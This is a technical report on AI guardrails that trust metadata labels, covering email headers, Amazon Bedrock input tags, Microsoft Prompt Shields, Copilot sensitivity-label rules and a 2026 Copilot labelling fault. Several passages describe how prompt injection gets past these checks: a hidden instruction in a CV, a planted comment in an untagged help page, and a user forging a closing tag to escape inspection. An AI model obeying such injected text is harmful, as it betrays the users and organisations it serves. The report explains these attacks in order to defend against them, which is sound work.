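# Guardrails that trust metadata labels set earlier in an AI system

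## What a metadata label is, and how a guardrail comes to depend on one

A metadata label is a field attached to a piece of content or a request that describes its source, author, sensitivity or risk. Examples include the "confidential" marking on an office document and the line in an email's header that records whether the sender's address passed a test. Many AI products consist of several programs, called stages, that run in sequence and pass these labels to one another along with the content.

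A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that inspects, blocks or alters the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails examine the content itself. Others use a label that an earlier stage wrote to decide whether to examine the content at all, or whether to allow an action. These are label-dependent checks, and a bad label can make them fail even when their own code is correct.

Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, is a major source of pressure on these checks. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to developers joining their own instructions and outside material into one text, then treating the model's answer as if the two had been kept separate. For instance, recruitment software might ask a large language model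 to score each CV, and an applicant might hide a line in the CV that orders the model to approve it. The model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the employer's order from the applicant's. Google, writing about the defences of its own office products, does not expect a one-time fix.

### One email, five stages

An employee uses an office assistant that can read their mail. A supplier writes to the employee about a late delivery, and the employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages and book a call. The assistant in this table is an invented composite, but most of its parts have counterparts in real products.

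| Stage | What it does | Labels it writes | Later check that reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Receives and scans the supplier's message | Result of the sender test, spam score, sensitivity | Retrieval, which leaves out some messages by origin or sensitivity |
| Retrieval | Finds the messages that bear on the request | Source of each passage, such as "external email" | Tool runner and output filter |
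| Model | Writes the summary and requests the calendar tool | Name of the tool and the reason for using it | Tool runner, which decides whether to ask the employee first |
| Tool runner | Books the call | Source of the tool's result, record of the employee's approval | Output filter, and the permission check on the next action |
| Output filter | Inspects the answer before the employee sees it | Verdict on the answer | Any program that stores or forwards the answer |

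The gateway writes the most labels. It tests whether the message came by a route that the sender's domain has approved, and records the result in a header field called Authentication-Results. In the internet standard for that field, *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, Kucherawy (2019) expects later programs to apply "more or less stringent content checks" depending on the result. Microsoft's mail service adds a spam score. A score of -1 means that the message skipped spam filtering, for example because its sender was on a safe list (Microsoft, *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP*). The gateway can also look for prompt injection. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), an article for administrators, describes a Defender feature, in public preview by July 2026, that gives messages containing prompt injection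 the verdict "high-confidence phishing" and quarantines them before they reach a mailbox or an assistant.

The sender's own software usually applies a sensitivity label. Microsoft's developer documentation describes the label as a set of named values stored inside a file or, for email, in a single header. Products that guard against data leaks typically check for one of those names.

Retrieval can then act on a label without reading the message. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, a new rule keeps Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, from using any message whose sender's domain is missing from the organisation's list of accepted domains. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) dates general release to June 2027. The rule would exclude the supplier's message from the summary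 even if it were harmless. According to Google's guidance for administrators, its assistant, Gemini, checks content at this point instead, analysing each message for threats before summarising it and leaving out the suspicious ones.

If the supplier's message gets through, the model receives it in one long text with the employee's request, and role tags mark who is speaking. When the model requests the calendar tool, the tool runner checks whose request this is, whether the tool is classed as harmless and whether the employee has approved the booking. The output filter runs last. Google describes one for Gemini that uses its Safe Browsing service to identify and remove suspicious links from answers. Suppose the composite assistant, to save time, scans links only in answers that drew on external mail. If retrieval marks the supplier's message as internal, the filter won't scan the links in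 an answer that drew on that message.

### Why designers rely on labels

Reading a label takes almost no computation, while examining content may mean running a second model on every message, retrieved passage and answer as the user waits. Kucherawy lists saving work as one of the main purposes of the Authentication-Results field in email. A server at the border does the authentication, and the mail programs behind it read the result.

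Labels also cut false alarms. Many companies send their staff imitation phishing messages as training. A good content check will stop these messages, because only information from outside the text can show that the company's own security team sent them. Microsoft gives administrators a separate delivery policy for these messages. Text alone may not identify the author of other messages either, since a request to pay an invoice may contain the same words whether the finance director or a stranger wrote it.

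Another argument for relying on labels comes from people who distrust content checks. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack without limit, and prefers fixed rules that constrain what the system can do. One such rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a set of slides for the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brauchler calls guardrails statistical measures that offer no hard guarantee. One alternative Brauchler proposes is "trust tagging", which puts a trust label on all application data and adjusts the model's powers to match. Both proposals need provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what it passed through. They rely less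 on spotting bad text and more on correct labels, which is probably an improvement as long as outsiders cannot write the labels.

### How a label fails

A label may be missing because no stage wrote one. Shared mailboxes are a likely place for missing labels. They often receive mail from outside, and Copilot can read them on behalf of any user with delegated access. Office 365 for IT Pros concludes that each shared mailbox receiving external mail should have its own licence for the Defender plan that includes the prompt-injection check. The next check may treat an unlabelled item as harmless or as unknown, depending on its default.

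A label is wrong when a stage records an incorrect value, as when a classifier rates a payroll file as public. A related problem occurs when a label is accurate but a reader takes it to mean too much. Kucherawy gives the example of an attacker who registers a domain one character different from a familiar one and signs the mail properly. The signature test correctly records a pass, even though the attacker chose the name to mislead.

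Forgery means writing a label without the authority to do so. The Authentication-Results field often has no protection of its own, so anyone can send a message that already contains one in the receiving organisation's name. The standard therefore requires the organisation's servers to delete any such field that did not arrive from a trusted internal server.

A stale label was correct when it was set but may no longer be. For example, when someone forwards a message as an attachment, the attached message still contains its old test results. Kucherawy advises mail programs to ignore these results because the tests may have happened long ago.

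A label can also get lost between stages. *Email handling*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, explains that an email header holds only one sensitivity label for each organisation. If somebody changes the label on a reply, the new values overwrite the old. The guidance also says that automatic labelling rules may not apply when an incoming email already carries a label that the receiving organisation recognises, unless an administrator has ticked an option to replace existing labels of the same or lower priority.

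Finally, a correct label may arrive intact and have no effect. If a tool returns a record with its classification to an AI agent (a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions), the agent has to parse the label, interpret it and act on it, and it can fail at each step (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026, *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*).

Forgery is always deliberate, but the other failures can be accidental or caused by an attacker. Whether a failure is deliberate matters more than its type. Accidental errors tend to affect harmful and harmless items alike, so an organisation can estimate their rate from a sample of ordinary traffic. An attacker causes errors specifically on harmful items, and a sample of earlier traffic will not show these errors.

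### Two older descriptions of the problem

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory. The compiler had a licence to write files in that directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing records.

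The licence was genuine, but it described the compiler, and the check needed to establish for whom the compiler was making this request. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it to give.

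An assistant that reads a supplier's email while holding an employee's privileges is in much the same position as the compiler. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because designers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact of the fault in a model. Brauchler's working rule is to trust a model exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives. Akidau and colleagues extend the point to chains of agents, where a compromised agent can forge, drop or misrepresent the user's identity at each handover. They propose out-of-band metadata, which consists of labels in a channel that the model can't read or write.

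The other description comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of flaws in software and hardware. Its 2010 entry *CWE-807*, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", covers any protection mechanism that relies on the existence or value of an input that an untrusted party can modify. In one of its examples, a medical records site marks a visitor as authenticated after a successful login by storing a cookie, a small piece of data, in the visitor's browser. On later visits, the site skips the password check if it finds the cookie. The programmer assumed that only a successful login could set the cookie, but visitors control their own browsers and can set it themselves.

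MITRE recommends keeping such data on the server. If the data must pass through other parties, the entry advises adding a message authentication code, a short value, computed with a secret key, that reveals any later change. The code doesn't help if the label was already wrong when the server added it.

The same flaw occurs in AI agents. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, part of a public vulnerability database, links 222 vulnerabilities to CWE-807. One of them, from April 2026, is in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In versions before 2026.3.22, OpenClaw's permission check accepted conflicting hints about a tool's identity, including hints from the request's own input. A false identity could suppress the usual warning before a dangerous tool was used.

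### The arithmetic of a skipped check

Suppose that a fraction *s* of harmful items carries a label that means "skip the content check", and that the content check catches a fraction *d* of the rest. The system misses every item in the skipped fraction and a share 1 − *d* of the remainder:

share missed = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

In an illustrative example, a content check catches 95 per cent of the harmful items it examines. With no skip labels, it misses 50 out of 1,000. If 2 per cent of the harmful items carry a skip label, 20 go through unexamined and the check misses 49 of the other 980, so the system misses 69 in total.

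The formula expands to (1 − *d*) + *sd*, so the labels add *sd* to what the content check would miss on its own. A better content check does not remove this addition. If *d* rises to 0.99, the system misses about 30 items, 20 of them because of their labels, and it would still miss those 20 with a perfect check.

A designer might still accept the label because it reduces false alarms. Suppose 100,000 harmless messages also arrive, and the content check wrongly stops 1 per cent of them. If 60 per cent of the harmless messages carry the skip label, false alarms fall from 1,000 to 400, but the guardrail misses 19 more harmful messages. That trade-off would be sensible for many organisations.

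The trade-off is worthwhile only while *s* stays near 2 per cent, which is a plausible rate for accidental mislabelling. If senders can set the label themselves, *s* can approach 1. At 0.5 the system misses 525 of the 1,000 harmful items, and at 1 it misses all of them whatever the value of *d*. Only another check that runs regardless of the label can then catch any. If that check catches a fraction *e* of the skipped items, the first term of the formula falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *e*). With every harmful item labelled "skip" and *e* at 0.9, the system misses 100.

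A check that depends on a label raises four questions: who writes the label, what carries it, what the system skips because of it, and what else the system checks. Research on AI agents has covered these questions unevenly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on the records that agents leave behind. It examines how systems produce these records and protect them against modification, and it found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

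Microsoft's rule for bypassing spam filtering is one example. An administrator sets up the rule, which writes a label into a message's header, and the message then skips spam filtering. The rule may rely on the sender's address, which the sender supplies, and Microsoft warns administrators to require more than the address or domain. Microsoft still scans the message for malware, and it still blocks high-confidence phishing if the organisation's mail goes to Microsoft first. If the mail passes through another company's service on the way, the rule lets messages that Microsoft has identified as high-confidence phishing into the inbox.

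## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: checking only the text that a developer has tagged

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that companies use to run language models inside their own applications. AWS also offers a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filters cover harmful content such as hate and violence, attempts to override the developer's instructions, topics and words that the customer has banned, and personal information. They check both the prompt and the model's response.

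A developer can limit the guardrail's check to certain passages of a prompt by tagging them. The tag is a metadata label that means "inspect this", and the developer's own program writes it. If a prompt contains a tag, any untagged text goes to the model unchecked.

### The rules for tagged and untagged text

An application's prompt typically combines the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's question and sometimes retrieved documents. To tag the question, the application encloses it in a pair of XML tags. The tag name consists of a fixed prefix, which AWS reserves for this purpose, and a suffix of 1 to 20 letters and digits. The application also sends the suffix in a separate configuration field, which the guardrail uses to find the tagged text. One prompt can contain several tagged passages.

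According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, a guardrail processes only the text inside tags if a prompt contains any, and otherwise processes the whole prompt. The exception is the filter for prompt attacks, which doesn't run without tags. AWS defines a prompt attack as a user's attempt to bypass the model's safety training, override the developer's instructions or, on its higher service tier, extract the system prompt.

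| Tags in the prompt | Prompt-attack filter | Other filters on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not run | Evaluate the whole prompt |
| Around the user's question | Evaluates the question | Evaluate the question |

If a developer forgets the tags, the prompt-attack filter does not run, but the other filters still check the whole prompt. If the developer then tags the question to turn that filter on, the other filters stop checking the rest of the prompt.

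### Amazon's reasons for leaving text out

AWS's main argument for checking only tagged text is that it reduces false alarms. In the example in AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a bank uses the system prompt to tell the model that it is a polite banking assistant, and a user tells it that it is an expert in a different field. The bank's instruction is legitimate and the user's is an attack, but both tell the model what it is, so a filter that read both could easily block the bank's instruction.

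AWS also notes that a chat application resends the earlier conversation with each new message, and the guardrail may already have evaluated those earlier turns. Checking less text is also faster, and it costs less because AWS charges for each filter by the amount of text it processes.

### Marking text in the other Bedrock interfaces

Input tags work only with InvokeModel, the Bedrock interface in the examples so far, and with its streaming version. A second interface, Converse, takes a conversation as a list of messages, each made up of blocks. The developer marks a block for inspection by putting it in a field named guardContent.

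AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* describes separate rules for the system prompt and the messages. The guardrail evaluates only the parts of the system prompt that the developer has marked. If any message contains a marked block, the guardrail evaluates only the marked blocks in the messages. If none does, it evaluates all the messages. In one of AWS's examples, a user's message contains an unmarked instruction to answer only with a list of songs and a marked request for heavy metal songs. The guardrail's trace, an optional record returned with the response, counts 39 of the 72 characters as guarded. The other 33 are the unmarked instruction. A security team could use this count to find requests in which most of the text went unexamined, but it doesn't show whether that text was safe.

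AWS says that with Converse the guardrail skips unmarked blocks entirely, but then gives an example in which a word filter still evaluates one. The marked blocks in that example are used only for a separate check on factual accuracy, so the other filters probably follow their default and evaluate the ordinary message text. A developer who relies on either behaviour should test it.

In a Converse request, the guardrail does not evaluate tool descriptions, the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool, or the results the application returns from the tool. It therefore does not check documents that an application retrieves through a tool call.

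A third interface, ApplyGuardrail, runs the filters without calling a model. The program sends the text to check and sets a field named "source" to INPUT for a user's text or OUTPUT for a model's. This field determines whether the guardrail applies its rules for prompts or for responses, but it does not select passages, because the guardrail checks whatever text the program sends. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) suggests checking a user's question before the application searches for documents. A retrieved document is neither a user's text nor a model's, so the developer has to decide which value fits better. AWS's sample configuration for the prompt-attack filter has a strength setting only for inputs, which suggests INPUT.

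### A retrieval example

In one AWS example of tagging, an application answers questions from "trusted documentation sources". AWS suggests that such an application may need to check only the user's question, because the developer wrote the system prompt and the search results come from a trusted source.

Suppose a company builds an assistant of this kind on its internal help pages. An employee asks how to set up a new phone, and the search finds two pages. Contractors can write comments on the second page. The figures are invented.

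| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | Characters | Tagged | Evaluated by the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | 1,200 | No | No |
| First help page | IT department | 4,000 | No | No |
| Second help page, with comments | IT department and contractors | 4,500 | No | No |
| Question | Employee | 300 | Yes | Yes |

The model receives all 10,000 characters, but the guardrail evaluates only 300 of them, or 3 per cent. If a comment on the second page contains an instruction aimed at the model, the filters on the prompt never process it, and the employee's harmless question passes. In the miss-rate formula, *s* is 1 for every attack that arrives through a help page.

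The guardrail still evaluates the answer and would catch abusive language or a banned word, but it might well pass an answer that gave the employee a false support number. Bedrock's contextual grounding check, which scores how well an answer agrees with a reference text, would not necessarily help, because the false number may appear in the reference text, and an answer that repeats it would agree with that text.

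Setting up the grounding check can exempt text from other checks. The developer has to mark the help pages as the "grounding source", and AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that every other filter, including the one for prompt attacks, skips text that has only this mark. A developer might add the mark to make answers more accurate without meaning to exempt the pages from other filters. To keep the other filters on these pages, the developer can give them a second mark, guard_content, or, with InvokeModel, put the grounding tag inside an ordinary input tag.

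### What a random suffix protects

AWS recommends a new, random suffix for every request. With a fixed suffix, a malicious user could write the closing marker inside a question and continue after it. The guardrail would end the tagged passage there and skip the rest of the user's text. A user who cannot predict the suffix cannot write a working marker. If capital and small letters count as different, a 20-character suffix has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values. The three-character suffix in AWS's examples has 238,328, and an attacker could keep guessing if a program used the same one every time.

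The suffix protects the tag's boundary against forgery by the user, but it doesn't affect where the developer puts the tag. The contractor in the example doesn't need to guess a suffix, because the help page was never inside the tags. Converse has no suffix, since the request's structure already separates the blocks, but developers who use it must still decide what to mark.

### Letting the organisation overrule the developer

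A large company may have many teams building on Bedrock, and its security staff can't review every team's tags. On 3 April 2026 AWS released a way to enforce one guardrail across all of an organisation's accounts (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The administrator can set the guardrail to "comprehensive", so that it evaluates everything regardless of tags, or to "selective", so that it follows the developers' tags.

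AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* calls the comprehensive setting "the safer default" for administrators who don't want to rely on callers to tag the right content, and recommends the selective setting for those who trust callers to do so and want to save processing. An earlier preview, AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), stated the risk more directly. Its instructions told administrators to ignore tags to stop member accounts "bypassing" the guardrail, although the sample policy beneath them was set to honour the tags.

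Administrators can set the rule separately for system prompts and messages. The sample in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* uses selective checking for system prompts and comprehensive checking for messages. This seems a good compromise for the help-page assistant if it sends its search results in the messages. The developer's instructions wouldn't set off false alarms, and the filters would check the contractor's comment. They might still fail to flag it, because AWS describes prompt attacks as something users write and doesn't list a separate check for instructions hidden in documents.

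### Microsoft's separate checks for users and documents

Microsoft's Prompt Shields service does have a separate detector for prompt injection through third-party documents, emails and web pages, alongside one for attacks by the user. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the user-attack detector looks for techniques such as role-play and encoded requests, while the document detector also looks for commands to gather information, commit fraud or spread malware. The label describes the kind of text, and the service uses it to choose a detector.

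In the older version of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, the developer supplies that label. The safety system checks the latest user message by default, but it checks a retrieved document for hidden instructions only if the developer wraps the document in a fixed "documents" delimiter, according to Microsoft's guidance on embedding documents. A missing delimiter therefore has the same effect as a missing tag in Bedrock, at least for this detector.

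Microsoft protects the boundary differently from Amazon. Its delimiter is the same in every request, and the developer escapes the document's text by replacing special characters with codes. Microsoft says this lets the safety system parse the prompt correctly. Escaping probably also makes the delimiter harder to imitate, because the delimiter includes quotation marks, which look different in escaped text.

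Foundry's newer guardrails depend less on the developer's wrapping. They can scan the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The platform can identify a tool's response without a tag because any text the tool returns counts as a response, whoever wrote it. Microsoft offers the scans of tool calls and tool responses only in preview and only for agents built in its own agent service, and developers still have to include them in the guardrail. If the document detector raises too many false alarms, Microsoft suggests that developers consider exempting trusted sources, which is the same decision they face in the help-page example.

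Other products select text by speaker. Kong sells a gateway, a program that sits between applications and models. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the gateway can send Bedrock Guardrails either the user's text alone or the full exchange, including the system prompt and the model's replies. A newer Bedrock interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, requires each message to be labelled with a speaker. AWS's *Concepts* lists the possible values as system, user and assistant, with no separate value for a retrieved document. This interface only returns scores, and the application decides what to do about them.

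### When selective checking is reasonable

Leaving a system prompt untagged is usually sound. The developer wrote it and can test it before release, and checking it again with every request would add cost and false alarms. This holds only if the system prompt is fixed text. Many applications insert material that the developer did not write, such as a customer's profile or a retrieved document.

It is harder to decide whether a guardrail can skip earlier turns of a conversation. Skipping them makes sense if the guardrail checked each turn on arrival with the same filters and nobody could alter the stored conversation afterwards. Even then, a message that is harmless alone may be part of an attack spread over several turns. AWS has begun to address this. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that on 29 November AWS announced checks that consider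 the system prompt and relevant earlier turns, which the application still has to supply.

A developer who leaves a source of retrieved documents untagged needs to be sure that no outsider can add text to it. People often call a source "trusted" because its facts are reliable or because their own company owns it, but neither rules out text from outsiders. Even a company's own site can contain such text in comments, uploaded files, support tickets and pages copied from the web.

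Even if outsiders can edit a page, a company can avoid checking it with every question. It could run each page through ApplyGuardrail when the page enters the search index and again after every edit. If employees' questions retrieve a page 500 times between edits, the company pays for one check instead of 500. But it would have to recheck the whole index whenever it changed its filters. Text that changes too often for this, such as a live comments section, belongs inside the tags.

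## Microsoft 365 Copilot: excluding documents by sensitivity label

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's files and email. An administrator can keep some of that material out of the answers with sensitivity labels, the "Confidential" or "Public" markings that Microsoft's office products attach to documents and messages. A label makes Copilot leave out a whole document, whereas a tag in Bedrock makes the guardrail inspect a passage. Documents without a label stay available to Copilot.

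A data loss prevention (DLP) rule acts on the label. Administrators write these rules in Purview, Microsoft's set of data-security tools.

### How a document gets its label

Each organisation defines and ranks its own labels. A fictional company in Microsoft's documentation has five: Highly Confidential, Confidential, Internal, Public and Personal. Employees can label a document by hand as they work on it. In May 2026 Microsoft was extending manual labelling to video files in SharePoint and OneDrive, its cloud storage services.

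Some documents get their label from the library they are stored in or the meeting they came from. A SharePoint library can apply a default label to new and modified files. In November 2026 Microsoft released a preview that also applies the default to files already in the library, without anyone opening them. Another preview copies a meeting's label to its recording, transcript and notes. Default labels are quick to set up, but they are based on the library rather than the document's content, so a lunch menu saved among the finance files gets the finance label.

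Purview can also search files for "sensitive information types", such as credit card numbers or US Social Security numbers, and automatically label those that match. According to a November 2026 post on Microsoft's *information protection and governance* blog, an organisation can now label up to 500,000 files a day this way, up from 100,000. A company with 20 million matching files would need 40 days to label them all at the new limit, compared with 200 at the old one.

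### What the rule does

Microsoft dates the Copilot rule to November 2024. It extended the rule to email between June and September 2025, according to a Microsoft notice (2025). The administrator applies the rule to Copilot, chooses one or more labels, and sets the action to prevent processing. Copilot then does not use the content of items with any of those labels in its answers.

An excluded item can still appear in the answer's citations. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, lists citations and titles among the things that "still leak", so a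 descriptive file name can still reveal a document's subject.

Copilot works with the permissions of the person asking, and the rule doesn't change who may open a file. Bertram gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of board papers because somebody gave a project group access to it three years ago. Copilot will summarise the papers for the analyst unless a rule excludes them, and even then the analyst can still open and read them.

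This matters because permissions are often too broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, notes that many employees have access to far more files than anyone intended, through old group memberships and sites shared with the whole company. An employee might never have found those files by hand, but Copilot can find them in seconds.

Encryption is a stronger alternative. A label can encrypt a document and withhold the right to extract its text. Copilot then can't summarise the document in any application, but employees can't copy from it either. Another label setting blocks Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but Copilot Chat and Copilot in Teams can still use the document. This setting also disrupts other features in those four applications, such as text prediction, for documents with that label.

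### The fault of January and February 2026

Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising email marked confidential, despite a rule against it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. Microsoft issued service advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. It attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items labelled confidential in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

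The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports, from a log of Microsoft's alerts, that Microsoft identified the code issue and began deploying a patch within three hours of first logging the problem. Microsoft's first alert described Copilot Chat as "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack suggests that this mild wording is partly why few people noticed the fault until BleepingComputer, a technology news site, reported it two weeks later.

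About a week after the first alert, Microsoft said the issue had been going on since 21 January. The Stack could not establish whether a faulty update was released that day or the first complaints merely arrived then. On 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users. The next day it reported that some customers had confirmed the repair and that it expected to finish by its next update, scheduled for 24 February. As of 20 February the fix had reached most affected environments, according to TechInformed (2026). Microsoft had started the repair within hours but was still distributing it 17 days later.

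Microsoft told The Stack that the fault affected emails that users had written themselves and kept in those two folders in the desktop version of Outlook. It said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot had not behaved as intended. Microsoft said it had deployed a "configuration update" worldwide for enterprise customers.

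The claim about access is plausible, since people can normally read their own sent mail and drafts. But the rule exists to keep certain material away from Copilot even when the user may read it, and during the fault it failed to. The policies remained intact only in the sense that nobody's settings had changed. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) also points out that the two folders presumably held whole threads, including messages from other people.

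Microsoft's description suggests that the code that selects email for Copilot failed to exclude these messages, so enforcing the label was probably never left to the language model. Some commentators instead blamed the AI for disobeying the label. A security executive told TechInformed that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction".

Microsoft did not disclose when the defect entered its software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. It also did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations. One known affected organisation is the UK's National Health Service, which flagged the issue internally, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident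 report explaining, among other things, whether the error had always existed. It also questioned Microsoft's testing, because confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and that folder seems easy to test.

### What the rule covers

Even when the rule works as designed, it leaves out some kinds of content. The table combines Microsoft's documentation with its later notices.

| Content | Does the label rule apply? |
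|---|---|
| Email sent on or after 1 January 2025 | Yes |
| Older email | No |
| Calendar invitations | No |
| Files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Yes, for supported file types |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored elsewhere, including on a laptop | Yes, after a rollout that Microsoft scheduled for April to June 2026 |
| Files that a user uploads into a prompt | No; a content check is due in preview in January 2027 |

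Microsoft's documentation page, as of June 2026, confirms the limits on email, calendar invitations and uploads. It still listed only SharePoint and OneDrive as storage locations, although Microsoft was extending the rule to others. Uploads were still not covered at the start of December, when Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, warned security chiefs that Purview does not scan files uploaded or linked in Copilot prompts.

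Because of the date limit on email, the rule doesn't apply to a confidential message from December 2024, even if the message's label matches the rule's condition. An organisation that wants to keep Copilot away from older mail needs another control, such as encryption.

Delays in applying a rule create shorter gaps in protection. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Copilot checks the rule when a file opens, so if an employee adds a label while working on the file, the rule takes effect only the next time someone opens it. Microsoft says changes to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but a new rule may take much longer. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, tested the rule that excludes external email and found that it took days to work, although Purview's administration page showed synchronisation as complete. Administrators should therefore test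 a new rule with a sample message before relying on it.

Microsoft has also been extending the rules to Cowork, an assistant that can run scheduled prompts and carry out tasks in a browser. In a roadmap entry, Microsoft (2026) planned general release for October 2026, with one policy covering both products.

### Reading the label from the Office application

The wider storage coverage became possible because Microsoft changed how it gets the label. AugLoop, a Microsoft service that works with the Office applications, used to look up a file's label through Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to data in its cloud. This required the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, so AugLoop could not find the label of a file on a laptop. After the change, the Office application reads the label and passes it to AugLoop, according to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing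 of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

Microsoft made the change because customers had asked for consistent protection across local and cloud files. It applies automatically to organisations that already have a suitable rule. The rollout was delayed more than once, and by June Microsoft expected to finish it at the end of that month.

The source of the label has also changed, from Microsoft's server, which used its own record of the file, to the program on the employee's device. This is clearly an improvement for files that exist only on that device, because the server has no record of them and so couldn't supply a label. A file in SharePoint has both a server record and a label that the application can read, so a service could compare the two. Microsoft doesn't say in the notice whether AugLoop compares them.

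### Labels on files that Copilot writes

Copilot also produces documents, and a summary of a confidential file may be as sensitive as the file itself. If the summary has no label, the rule won't exclude it from later answers.

Since a release on 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates inherit the highest-ranking label among their sources. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) traces earlier versions of this feature to 2024, when Copilot in Word began to copy a referenced file's label to a new draft. PowerPoint and Outlook also have the feature. If Copilot cannot apply a label to a generated file, it notifies the user, who should decide how to classify the file before sharing or storing it.

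Kusenberg tested the feature with synthetic documents about a fictional acquisition. During the conversation, Copilot displayed the label Highly Confidential. Kusenberg then asked for a Word report without mentioning labels, and Word showed Highly Confidential in the finished file's sensitivity bar. Copilot also wrote that the report kept its classification, but Kusenberg rightly doesn't treat that sentence as evidence, because a model wrote it. Later checks read the label in the file. This was a single demonstration, and Kusenberg cautions against assuming that every file type or agent behaves the same way.

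Kusenberg describes inheritance as classification by provenance, since Copilot doesn't assess the new text. This makes the outcome predictable but sometimes too strict. If a report draws on nine Internal documents and takes only a meeting date from a tenth that is Highly Confidential, the whole report becomes Highly Confidential. In Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, it also inherits the label's protection settings, which may stop colleagues from opening it. If a rule excludes that label, Copilot can't use the report later, even to answer a question about the Internal material.

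The opposite error occurs when the sources have no labels. A report compiled from ten unlabelled salary files has no label to inherit, however sensitive the figures are. Inheritance preserves earlier labelling decisions but can't replace a missing one. (FIDES and CaMeL, the subject of a later section, use more general rules for combining labels.)

### Excluding email from outside the organisation

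The sensitivity rule keeps confidential material out of Copilot's answers. The external-email rule mentioned earlier addresses a different risk by keeping out text that might contain hidden instructions. Microsoft presents it as a way to reduce prompt injection from untrusted senders.

The external email rule is off by default. An administrator who turns it on can choose which employees it covers, and those employees see a notice when Copilot withholds something (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). Unlike the sensitivity rule, the external email rule removes excluded messages from Copilot's citations as well as its answers. Employees can still read the messages in their mailboxes.

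Because the rule checks only the sender's domain, an attacker can't get past it by rewording a message. But it would make Copilot much less useful for email in departments that depend on outside correspondence, such as purchasing. An internal audit team might barely notice the rule, so applying it to selected employees is probably more practical than applying it to everyone.

Microsoft originally planned general release for late July 2026 and has since postponed it twice, most recently to June 2027.

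### Sensitive files without a label

Bertram points out that the sensitivity rule matches labels, so it has no effect on an unlabelled library. Bertram adds that an administrator cannot write a single rule that catches everything without a label.

Microsoft plans to address this with a preview in January 2027. Purview will be able to detect sensitive information in a file that Copilot retrieves to answer a question, and a DLP rule will be able to block the file even if it has no label. The preview will also cover files that a user attaches or links to in a prompt. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks Copilot to analyse an unlabelled financial planning document. Purview finds a bank routing number in the document, and the rule keeps Copilot from using it.

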